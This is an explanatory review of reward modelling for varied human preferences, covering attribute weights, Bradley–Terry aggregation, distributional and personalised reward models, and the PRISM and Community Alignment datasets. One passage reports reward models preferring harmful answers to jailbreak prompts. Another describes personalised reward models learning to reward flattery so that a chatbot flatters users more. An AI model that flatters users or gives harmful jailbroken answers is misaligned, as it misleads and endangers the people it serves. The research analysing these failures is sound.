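The simplest way to combine attribute scores is with fixed weights. To train chatbots with HelpSteer2, Nvidia used

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Complexity and verbosity had zero weight. The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, so a different set of prompts could call for different weights. For example, someone who asks for a bedtime story probably cares less about correctness than someone who asks about a medicine.

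A user or developer can also set a target score for each attribute. This lets them ask for a moderate amount of an attribute, whereas a positive weight always favors more. Nvidia trained chatbots to produce answers with requested attribute scores. It then asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 on complexity and verbosity. Asking for 4 on everything gave worse results. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses the HelpSteer2 attributes to define many targets and tests how well models adapt to them.

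Learned weights, as in VisionReward, reflect people's choices rather than a developer's assumptions. But they describe everyone who made those choices as a group, so opposite tastes can cancel out, as with the floral milk carton. Using different weights for each person avoids this problem.

Xu and colleagues also tried to avoid trade-offs when they trained a video generator, using only pairs in which one video was at least as good as the other on every dimension. Training on ordinary pairs had lowered the generator's score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697, while training on the selected pairs raised it to 1.766. These scores come from VisionReward, so they don't show that people would notice the difference. The rule also discards every pair in which people had to give up one quality to get another, and those pairs contain the most information about which qualities people value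 more.

### Qualities that rise and fall together

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so their effects are hard to separate. Swapping their weights in Nvidia's formula would typically change an answer's total by only about 0.06, while the totals vary by about 2. The weights could matter much more for an answer that is correct but useless, but the data contain few of those.

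A correlation this high could be real, since wrong answers are rarely helpful. It could also be a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects their ratings of specific qualities, so a rater who likes an answer may give it high marks for correctness without checking. The low correlation between helpfulness and verbosity (0.06) doesn't rule out a halo effect, which should mainly affect ratings of qualities that imply praise, and verbosity doesn't. One test would be to add a factual error to a well-written answer and see whether its coherence score falls too. Another would be to have a different person score each attribute, so that one person's overall impression couldn't affect every score.

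VisionReward also had problems with correlated questions. Xu and colleagues found that some questions got negative weights even though people were more likely to prefer an image when the answer was yes. This can happen when several questions measure nearly the same thing and the regression uses one to correct for another. The researchers therefore set negative weights to zero and repeated the regression.

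As a result, 27 of the 60 published image questions have a weight of zero, including "Are the colors beautiful?" People may still care about these qualities. For example, avoiding a negative emotional response has a weight of zero, presumably because other questions had already captured its effect. Yet its correlation with preference (0.18) is higher than that of evoking a very positive response (0.07), which has a nonzero weight. The weights therefore don't show which qualities matter, just as they wouldn't for steering wheels whose spokes and rims always vary together.

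### Who chooses the attributes

Kansei engineers start from hundreds of collected words, but Nvidia gave its raters five attributes, none of which is about humour, warmth or originality. If one goldfish poem is funnier than the other, a rater can record this only by giving the funnier one a higher score for helpfulness. The model's training data would then show that the poem was better but not why, which is the problem that HelpSteer was meant to solve.

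Adding attributes costs money and may not improve predictions. On RewardBench, the regression model trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better than the one trained on all five attributes, but that benchmark barely tests humour. To test whether a list of attributes is complete, a developer could check whether people still consistently prefer one of two answers that have the same score on every attribute.

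Another approach is to take the attributes from what people write. *RLBFF* (2025), also from Nvidia, extracts principles from human feedback, chosen so that a model can say yes or no to whether an answer satisfies each one. The reward model learns to make this judgment for any given principle, and users can name the principles they care about when they use it. This is closer to how Kansei engineers collect words, although they would also ask whether two people who both want a "warm" answer mean the same thing.

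## Reward models that learn how raters differ

A "warm" answer may please one person and irritate another, so a developer who scores warmth separately still has to decide whose reaction counts. Most developers don't decide this explicitly and use a training method that fits a single score to everybody's choices.

### What one score does with a divided group

Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer goldfish poem A to poem B by 1 point on some scale of enjoyment, and the other 40 prefer B by 5 points. Everyone always picks the poem they prefer, so A wins 60% of the choices, and the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by

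ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The average difference in enjoyment favours B:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

If the 40 people preferred B by 500 points, their choices would be the same and A would still lead by 0.41.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They prove that a reward model trained on such choices ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each output any score.

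With two poems, Borda count is a simple majority vote, but a third poem can change the result. Suppose poem C is a worse version of B. The first 60 people rank the poems A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Poem | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Poem B now gets the highest score, although most people still prefer A to B. A's 60 supporters could make A come first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

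Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A few users need that information badly. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant.

A single score is less misleading when the hidden differences resemble random noise of the same kind for every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks outputs by their average utility (how much people value them). But they also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit rules for combining people's preferences, so a developer who picks the Bradley–Terry loss is also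 picking a voting rule, perhaps without meaning to.

### Is one person's point worth another's?

The calculation that favours B assumes that a point means the same amount of enjoyment for everyone. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives the example of one person who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 and another who rates the same films 7, 8 and 9. They agree on the order, but the first person's ratings span three times as many points, so that person has three times as much influence on the gaps between the films' average ratings. That person may care more about films or may just use more of the scale. If the 40 people who preferred poem B were just using more of the scale, and everyone's preference was worth 1 point, A would lead by 0.2.

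*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends the average with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both follow standard axioms for choosing between risky prospects, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't provide a way to compare one person's units with another's.

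In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose learning preferences from how long people take to choose as well as what they choose. They assume that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary at distance b on either side of the starting point, and that the evidence drifts faster when the difference in utility, v, is larger. The probability of choosing A is then 1 / [1 + exp(−2bv)], which is the Bradley–Terry formula, and people with stronger preferences tend to answer faster. With b = 1, someone who prefers a poem by 5 points takes about a quarter as long on average as someone who prefers one by 1 point. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together recover the average preference, even if each anonymous person chooses only once.

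The method works only if everyone has the same boundary. A cautious person with strong preferences may answer slowly, and the method would wrongly count that person as indifferent. Response times also include the time it takes to read long chatbot answers. The researchers discuss adjustments for both problems. They tested the method on simulated data and on an existing experiment about choices over time, not on chatbot answers. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, although collecting them would take almost no extra effort.

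Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that using the average can let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone. Liu and colleagues list the average as only one of several possible targets.

### Scores with a spread

A developer can at least find out where people disagree. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the reward model gives each output a range of scores instead of one. The simplest version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output and trains on

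loss = −ln Φ[(μ<sub>chosen</sub> − μ<sub>rejected</sub>) / √(s²<sub>chosen</sub> + s²<sub>rejected</sub>)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. A large spread makes the predicted choice less certain without moving the two means together.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's public dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They hid which instruction each rater had followed, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the conflict between the instructions showed up in the model's scores even though it wasn't labeled.

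They also used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so for 13%, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with the standard model's 68%. Judging answers this way makes sense for safety but could work poorly for taste, because it would favour a bland poem that nobody minds over one that 40% of people love.

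Adding a spread to each score still leaves poem B with the lower mean, because the formula must give A the higher mean to predict that 60% of people choose it, whatever the two spreads are. The formula also treats the two poems' scores as independent draws, so it doesn't show that the people who love B are the same people who dislike A.

Choices also don't determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. If poem A has a mean of 2, poem B has a mean of 1 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 76% of people choose A. It predicts the same with means of 20 and 10 and standard deviations of 10. Adding the same constant to every mean doesn't change the predictions either, as with ordinary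 Bradley–Terry scores.

Fang and colleagues fix both problems with two anchors, which are thresholds on the scale of quality. Suppose an output counts as acceptable above τ₁ and as good above τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of judgements that clear each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

The table gives an invented example with τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 1.

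| Poem | Judged acceptable | Judged good | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 69% | 50% | 1 | 2 |

The poems are equally good on average, but people disagree more about B. The anchors amount to a three-point rating scale (bad, acceptable, good), so they provide the fixed level that choices lack, as the rated paintings did for Zhao and colleagues.

Fang and colleagues report that their model beat others on four datasets, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Most preference datasets don't contain anchor labels, so they took the labels from another reward model's scores or from quality scores given by AI judges or people. If one reward model labels each answer once, the labels contain no disagreement between people. But the proof assumes that the labels reflect the same varied opinions as the choices, so the estimated spread may partly measure something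 other than differences of opinion.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the strength of preferences vary. It trains a language model directly on choices and multiplies the score difference by a sensitivity β drawn from a learned distribution. In tests on PRISM, a dataset that records who made each choice, this improved the average fit to demographic groups. But like a rater's reliability, β is always positive, so it can't represent opposite tastes.

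### What anonymous choices leave open

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly what a developer can learn from anonymous choices. It also considers the possibility that a rater has no preference and guesses, which forced choices conceal. The table shows three groups of people that each produce the same 60–40 split.

| Why A wins 60% of the choices | Two different people disagree | The same person, asked twice, disagrees | Would say "no preference" |
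|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans mildly towards A | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The first number is the same in every row, so anonymous choices can't separate the three groups. Asking the same people twice can. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in how they lean, and prove that

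τ = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement within a person)

In the three groups, τ is 0, 0.96 and 0.16. An option to abstain shows how many people were guessing. A developer needs both τ and the number of people guessing to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the model or ask people more questions. The researchers tested these results only on simulated data. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like stable taste. Someone without a preference who always clicks on the left-hand answer would also look consistent unless the researcher swaps the order of the answers.

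*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should ask whether a response reflects a preference at all before asking how to combine different people's preferences.

Repeated choices also don't solve the problem of intensity. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of repeats per person, two populations can make choices that look identical while their average utilities rank the options in opposite orders. Strong preferences cause much of the difficulty. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses B 95% of the time has a utility gap of 2.9 between the poems, while someone who chooses it 99% of the time has a gap of 4.6. Ten repeats often won't distinguish these people.

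### LoRe: shared scores and personal weights

If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can give each person their own scores. Fitting a separate reward model to each person would take far more choices than most people will make. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore have everyone share a few reward functions and give each person only a set of weights:

score for person i = w<sub>i1</sub>R<sub>1</sub>(answer) + w<sub>i2</sub>R<sub>2</sub>(answer) + … + w<sub>iB</sub>R<sub>B</sub>(answer)

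Each person's weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two answers' scores, as usual. For example, the first function might score poem A 2 points higher than poem B, while the second scores B 1 point higher than A.

| Person | Weights | A's lead | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 | 80% |
| Second | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 | 33% |

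In their experiments, Bose and colleagues started from a reward model called Skywork, which turns each answer into 4,096 numbers before scoring it. Each shared function is a weighted sum of those numbers. They learned the functions and everyone's weights on them together. For a new person, they kept the functions fixed and learned only that person's weights, which takes fewer choices.

The researchers used three datasets. For the first, they simulated 2,000 people by mixing the scores of ten reward models. In the second, 40 paid annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. The third is PRISM. The table shows the published accuracy for people who were not in the training data.

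| Dataset | Choices from each new person | Skywork alone | One retrained score for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, most diverse setting | 9 | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

A bug affected LoRe's published accuracies, including the gain of ten percentage points from about four choices per person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks around them, so a model could pick the right answer from its punctuation. When they corrected the code, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. The LoRe team told them that the bug had affected the published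 results. The figures in the table are unreliable until someone reruns all three experiments.

### Separating the population from the person

Eldagla and colleagues also changed the model. In LoRe, a person's weights mix what everyone likes with what only that person likes. Reward Basis Decomposition splits each weight into two parts:

weight for person u = population weight + individual deviation

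Setting every deviation to zero leaves an ordinary reward model with one score for everyone, so researchers can measure how much the personal part adds. The weights can be negative, so the model can represent one person liking a quality that another dislikes. In a test with simulated people and a single shared function, the personalised model predicted 89% of choices. LoRe predicted 51% because it couldn't give anyone a negative weight.

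The researchers then used real choices from PRISM and from Community Alignment, another dataset that records who made each choice. From Community Alignment, they used 200 people, who had made a median of 225 choices each. Their model was three percentage points more accurate than the existing reward model (64%), while the corrected LoRe was three points less accurate. LoRe had correctly predicted 99.5% of its training choices, so it had largely memorised them.

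All of the gain came from the population part. Removing the individual deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Giving the model more data about a new person didn't help either:

| Choices from each new person | Existing reward model | Population part only | With individual deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
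| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

On PRISM too, a person's own scores predicted their choices no better than another person's scores did.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could find individual tastes by using data with known differences between people. They first created 60 simulated people who disagreed about many answers. One set of scores for everyone predicted 52% of these people's choices, and personal scores predicted 91%. They then added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, reversed between two groups, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough choices per person for the method to detect a strong preference.

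But the researchers planted these preferences in the 4,096 numbers that Skywork produces, so the information the method needed was certain to be there. Real tastes may depend on qualities that those numbers barely record. Skywork's developers trained it to predict which answers people prefer in general, and that training does little to preserve the difference between dry humour and slapstick. So Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from this representation and these data, and don't conclude that individual preferences are absent.

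They don't mention three-mode analysis, but their result resembles that of the Chopin study. That study's "consensus" dimension corresponds roughly to the population part, and its "contrast" dimension, which added little to the fit, to the individual deviations. But the students used named scales, so the researchers could see that they disagreed mostly about what they liked rather than how they described it. A reward model trained on choices about overall preference has, in effect, a single scale. If two people choose different poems, their choices don't show whether they see different qualities in the poems or value the same qualities differently.

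### Ideal points

With LoRe's weights, more of whatever a shared function measures can never make an answer worse. *PAL* (2024) gives each person an ideal point instead. Its main version scores an answer by how close it is to that point:

score for person i = −(distance from the answer to person i's ideal point)²

On a scale from 1 to 7 for how sporty a steering wheel looks, someone whose ideal is 5 gives wheels at 3, 5 and 7 scores of −4, 0 and −4, so they prefer the middle one. A model with a single weight on sportiness could only predict that they prefer the least sporty wheel or the sportiest. PAL learns a few prototype ideal points and represents each person's ideal as a mixture of them, so people can fall anywhere between the prototypes. This suits tastes that form a continuum, as the Chopin students' seemed to.

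The difference from LoRe is smaller than it looks. If f is an answer's position and a is a person's ideal point, then

−|f − a|² = 2a·f − |f|² − |a|²

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when two answers are compared. This leaves personal weights on the answer's features, 2a·f, minus |f|², which is the same for everyone. LoRe could produce the same pattern if one of its shared functions measured |f|². A second version of PAL drops the distance, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

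### When varied users help

Kang (2026) observes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that the evidence on whether personalised reward models beat ordinary ones is mixed. Kang asks when a system with shared features and personal weights, like LoRe, can learn efficiently, and measures efficiency by regret, the total loss from giving people answers that aren't the best for them. Kang proves that regret can stay below a fixed limit however long the system runs if the users are diverse enough, meaning that their weights together cover every direction in the shared features that could change which answer is best. Without that diversity, regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

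Diversity helps because raters' choices provide information about the features they care about. If none of the raters cares about humour, their choices contain little information about which answers are funny, and adding another thousand such raters won't change that. Kansei engineers choose products that vary in every feature of interest, and a developer of personalised reward models would similarly have to choose raters who vary in how much they care about each feature.

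Kang's theorem covers a fixed set of users, each with one clearly best answer. A user choosing among goldfish poems often won't have one clear favorite. The theorem also assumes that the personal weights exist and affect people's choices, which Eldagla and colleagues failed to confirm in real data.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with a rubric of what that user wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that follows the rubric and one that deliberately avoids it, and the reward model has to prefer the answer that follows it.

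Human annotators scored the preferred answers and the others from 1 to 5. On the personal rubrics, the preferred answers averaged at least 4.8 and the others below 1.5. On helpfulness, the averages were about 4.9 and 4.4, so the preferred answers differ from the others mainly in how well they suit the user, but also somewhat in helpfulness.

| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
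| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in April 2026, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. Its developer and others have since released stronger models, so current models may score higher. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers it was judging, which may have helped it.

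The models in the table received no information about the user. Their scores therefore measure how well they can predict what someone wants from the question alone, and the small difference in general quality probably makes this easier. An AI judge given the rubrics agreed with the human ratings on 97.5% of pairs, so most of the gap between 76% and 97.5% may come from missing information rather than poor judgement.

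Ma and colleagues also gave reward models a user's past questions. Accuracy fell because general reward models have not learned to use such histories. When another model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. PAL performed close to guessing, but this is weak evidence about ideal points. PAL needs several choices from each person, and the benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt the method.

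### Dimensions without names

A user can also read and correct the list of likely wants, whereas LoRe's shared functions and the "personas" in Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' *EpiPersona* (2026) have no names. EpiPersona sorts each person's past choices into learned codes that are meant to reflect stable traits, then combines the codes with the current situation. A person who wants short answers at work and another who wants them while shopping could share a code. Zhang and colleagues avoid predefined dimensions such as humour because a fixed list may leave out something people care about.

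Naming the dimensions afterwards is difficult because the same predictions can come from different sets of dimensions. Suppose one model scores answers on humour, H, and brevity, B, and gives someone weights of 3 and 1. Another model uses the sum and the difference of the two:

3H + B = 2(H + B) + 1(H − B)

The second model gives the person weights of 2 and 1 and predicts the same choices, but its dimensions are "funny and short" and "funny but long". Eldagla and colleagues point out that different dimensions can also predict the same choices in their model, so its separate dimensions have no meaning of their own. Factor analysis of adjective ratings has the same ambiguity, but researchers can at least see which adjectives go with each dimension. The Chopin study used these adjectives to choose names such as "soothing–agitating".

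Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpreted only the overall population direction, which doesn't depend on how the model divides it up. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of answers that differed in one of eleven named qualities and measured whether the population direction lined up with each difference. On a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), it was related more closely than chance to seven qualities:

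| Quality | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.08 |
| Helpfulness | 0.06 |
| Fluency | 0.06 |
| Diversity | 0.06 |
| Formatting | 0.05 |
| Factuality | 0.04 |
| Repetition | −0.04 |

These values are tiny, and they depend on which AI model wrote the examples. When a second model wrote answers from the same instructions, its direction for "repetition" had an alignment of −0.25 with the first model's, so the two pointed in slightly opposite directions. The population direction also varied. Directions fitted to two separate halves of the people had an alignment of only 0.37, yet their scores correlated at 0.92, so the predictions are much more stable than any name a researcher might give the direction.

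Affective design research suggests a more direct way to find names. A developer could have people rate a few hundred answers on scales such as serious–playful and cold–warm, then check which ratings predict each person's scores.

### Rewarding flattery one person at a time

A developer may not want to serve some tastes. If a user regularly picks answers that praise their ideas, a personalised reward model can learn to score praise highly for that user. People who dislike flattery can outvote those who reward it when everyone shares one score, but not when each user has personal weights. The chatbot may then flatter the user more and collect further choices that seem to confirm the preference.

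Eldagla and colleagues included flattery among their eleven qualities. The existing reward model scored flattering answers lower (an alignment of −0.40), while the population direction learned from people's choices was not clearly related to flattery (−0.03). The study can't show whether some people reward flattery more than others, because the individual deviations contained no reliable signal.

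Saravanan and colleagues caution that systems should not preserve every persistent disagreement as pluralism. A developer could let personal weights vary for length and humour but give flattery the same weight for everyone. The developer would first have to find flattery among the unnamed dimensions, where it may be mixed with warmth or encouragement. A simpler check is to write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include praise, and see for which users the praise raises the score.

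## Cultural differences in preference data: PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment, the datasets researchers have used to test personal scores, both include people in several countries. Their designers wanted to know whether people from different cultures want different things from a chatbot.

### What PRISM asked

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 online workers born in 75 countries in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot. They also used sliders to rate how important different chatbot qualities were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe, or reflecting their values.

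Most participants then held six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant didn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated how well that model had done on most of the qualities in the survey and how much each quality had influenced their choice.

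PRISM asks about both named qualities and overall preference, as a good Kansei study does. Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings to choices partly because researchers can convert ratings into choices but not the reverse. They accept that sliders add noise and make ratings harder to compare between people.

Participants broadly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). Their importance scores in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. Those reasons closely matched how well they thought their favourite answer had performed. This match may mean that people knew why they chose an answer, or it may be a halo effect.

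### Rankings that depended on who was asked

Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into pairwise wins and ranked the 21 models. The models are long out of date, so the ranking itself is only of historical interest, but it varied with the participants and the topic. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr, another small model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while the opposite was true of Claude 2.

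Some of these shifts may be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were almost tied. Participants also wrote their own messages, so a model could rank higher in one region because people there asked about subjects it handled well. The researchers reduced this problem by using equal numbers of each type of conversation. Participants still disagreed when they had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

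### Sixty prompts in five countries

Meta's researchers controlled more of what people compared. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through the polling company YouGov. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel advice, and chose among four answers for each.

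Most prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found by factor analysis of the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Each prompt had four answers. The researchers chose one from each end of a dimension and one balanced answer, and added the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, counting traditional or survival answers as 0, balanced answers as 0.5, and secular-rational or self-expression answers as 1.

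In every country, people's scores centred on the middle but varied widely. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and an AI judge scored the answers on the same dimensions. Almost all the models scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. The researchers left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, an American's score on each would be based on only about three choices. Even if nobody had stable values and everyone picked at random among the remaining answers, about 30% of people would score within 0.17 of one end of the scale. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would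 show how much of the spread comes from real differences between people. The popularity of the default answer also suggests that many Americans were content with it, although it may have been better written than the others.

Models' answers are too similar even by measures that do not use people's scores. When a model independently answered the same prompt four times, the set included an answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably make the values more varied.

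### People can't choose what they aren't shown

Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers are secular, nobody's choice can reveal this preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, let f be how religious an answer is and w how much a person values that:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−w(f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>))]

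The table compares two people with opposite tastes, assuming the answers are alike in every other way.

| How much more religious A is than B | Person with w = 2 chooses A | Person with w = −2 chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |

When the answers don't differ, the two people behave identically, however many choices they make. Even with a small difference, each choice gives little information about w. It takes about 40 choices between the answers in the second row to learn as much about w as from one choice between those in the last row.

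Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare the problem to opinion polling, where the options offered affect the result. Kansei engineers avoid it by choosing samples that vary in the features they want to study. If every steering wheel in a study has three spokes, adding more raters can't show how a fourth would affect their ratings. Most developers of reward models instead use whatever answers a language model produces. PRISM has the same weakness, especially after the first message, when both answers come from the same model and people rate them more similarly.

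### Asking for varied answers

The Meta team's solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

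To measure the effect on training, the researchers took the opening messages from PRISM and collected answers in three ways. An AI judge then picked the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, and the researchers trained language models on these choices. The table shows how often the same judge rated the trained model as expressing the value better than the original model. A result of 50% means no change. These results are for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses the choices directly, without a separate reward model.

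| Value to learn | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Varied answers from one model worked better than independent answers from 21 models. The researchers tried four methods, two sizes of model and four values, and varied answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations. However, the judge applied a single clear preference throughout. The experiment shows that training can capture such a preference once the answers differ, but human raters are less consistent and care about many things at once.

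The method also gives less control than an orthogonal design like the one for the electrical enclosures. When a model is asked for responses with diverse values, its traditional response may also be warmer or longer than the others. A reward model could then learn a preference for tradition when people actually preferred the warmth.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset separate from the YouGov survey. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds are in languages other than English. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagreed about the same answers. Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal scores to part of this dataset, but these predicted choices no better than a shared score did, so varied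 answers are evidently not sufficient for learning individual tastes, though they are necessary.

### How much does country explain?

In the YouGov survey, the five countries differed little on the two value dimensions, although Inglehart and Welzel had found large differences between countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too ordinary to reveal such differences. The World Values Survey includes questions about God and abortion, whereas these participants were choosing between responses to everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or productivity tips.

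Country did matter for how often people chose the default answer, which received 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and only 35% in India. Indian participants may have liked the default less, or translation may have harmed it more. The main analysis leaves these choices out, so its value scores can't reflect the difference.

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave ten language models about 45 questions from the European Social Survey and calculated how closely each model's answers matched those of each of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. To estimate how much country explains the match, they tried to predict it from the person's country, from 15 characteristics such as education, income and religion, and from both.

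Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model, and 15% to 22% for most models. This was about as much as the 15 characteristics explained together, or more. Country and the characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation remained unexplained. The effect of country hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each sample to have the same mix of characteristics, so differences in the countries' populations did not account for it. But for most models, country explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about personal values, such as how much people identify with someone who values tradition.

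These figures measure how close people are to a language model, not which of its answers they prefer. The measure treats two people as alike if they are equally far from the model, even in opposite directions. Comparisons between countries also assume measurement invariance, which may not hold for every question. Still, the two studies suggest that how much country matters depends heavily on the topic, and that people within a country differ a great deal.

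### Testing reward models on culture

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tests reward models themselves, comparing the scores they give to possible answers to opinion questions with the opinions of different social groups. The models' scores tended to match the opinions of the same groups. When the groups were ranked by how closely each model matched their opinions on a set of American survey questions, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 between models. Switching from one reward model to another may therefore do little for a group whose opinions reward models usually score low.

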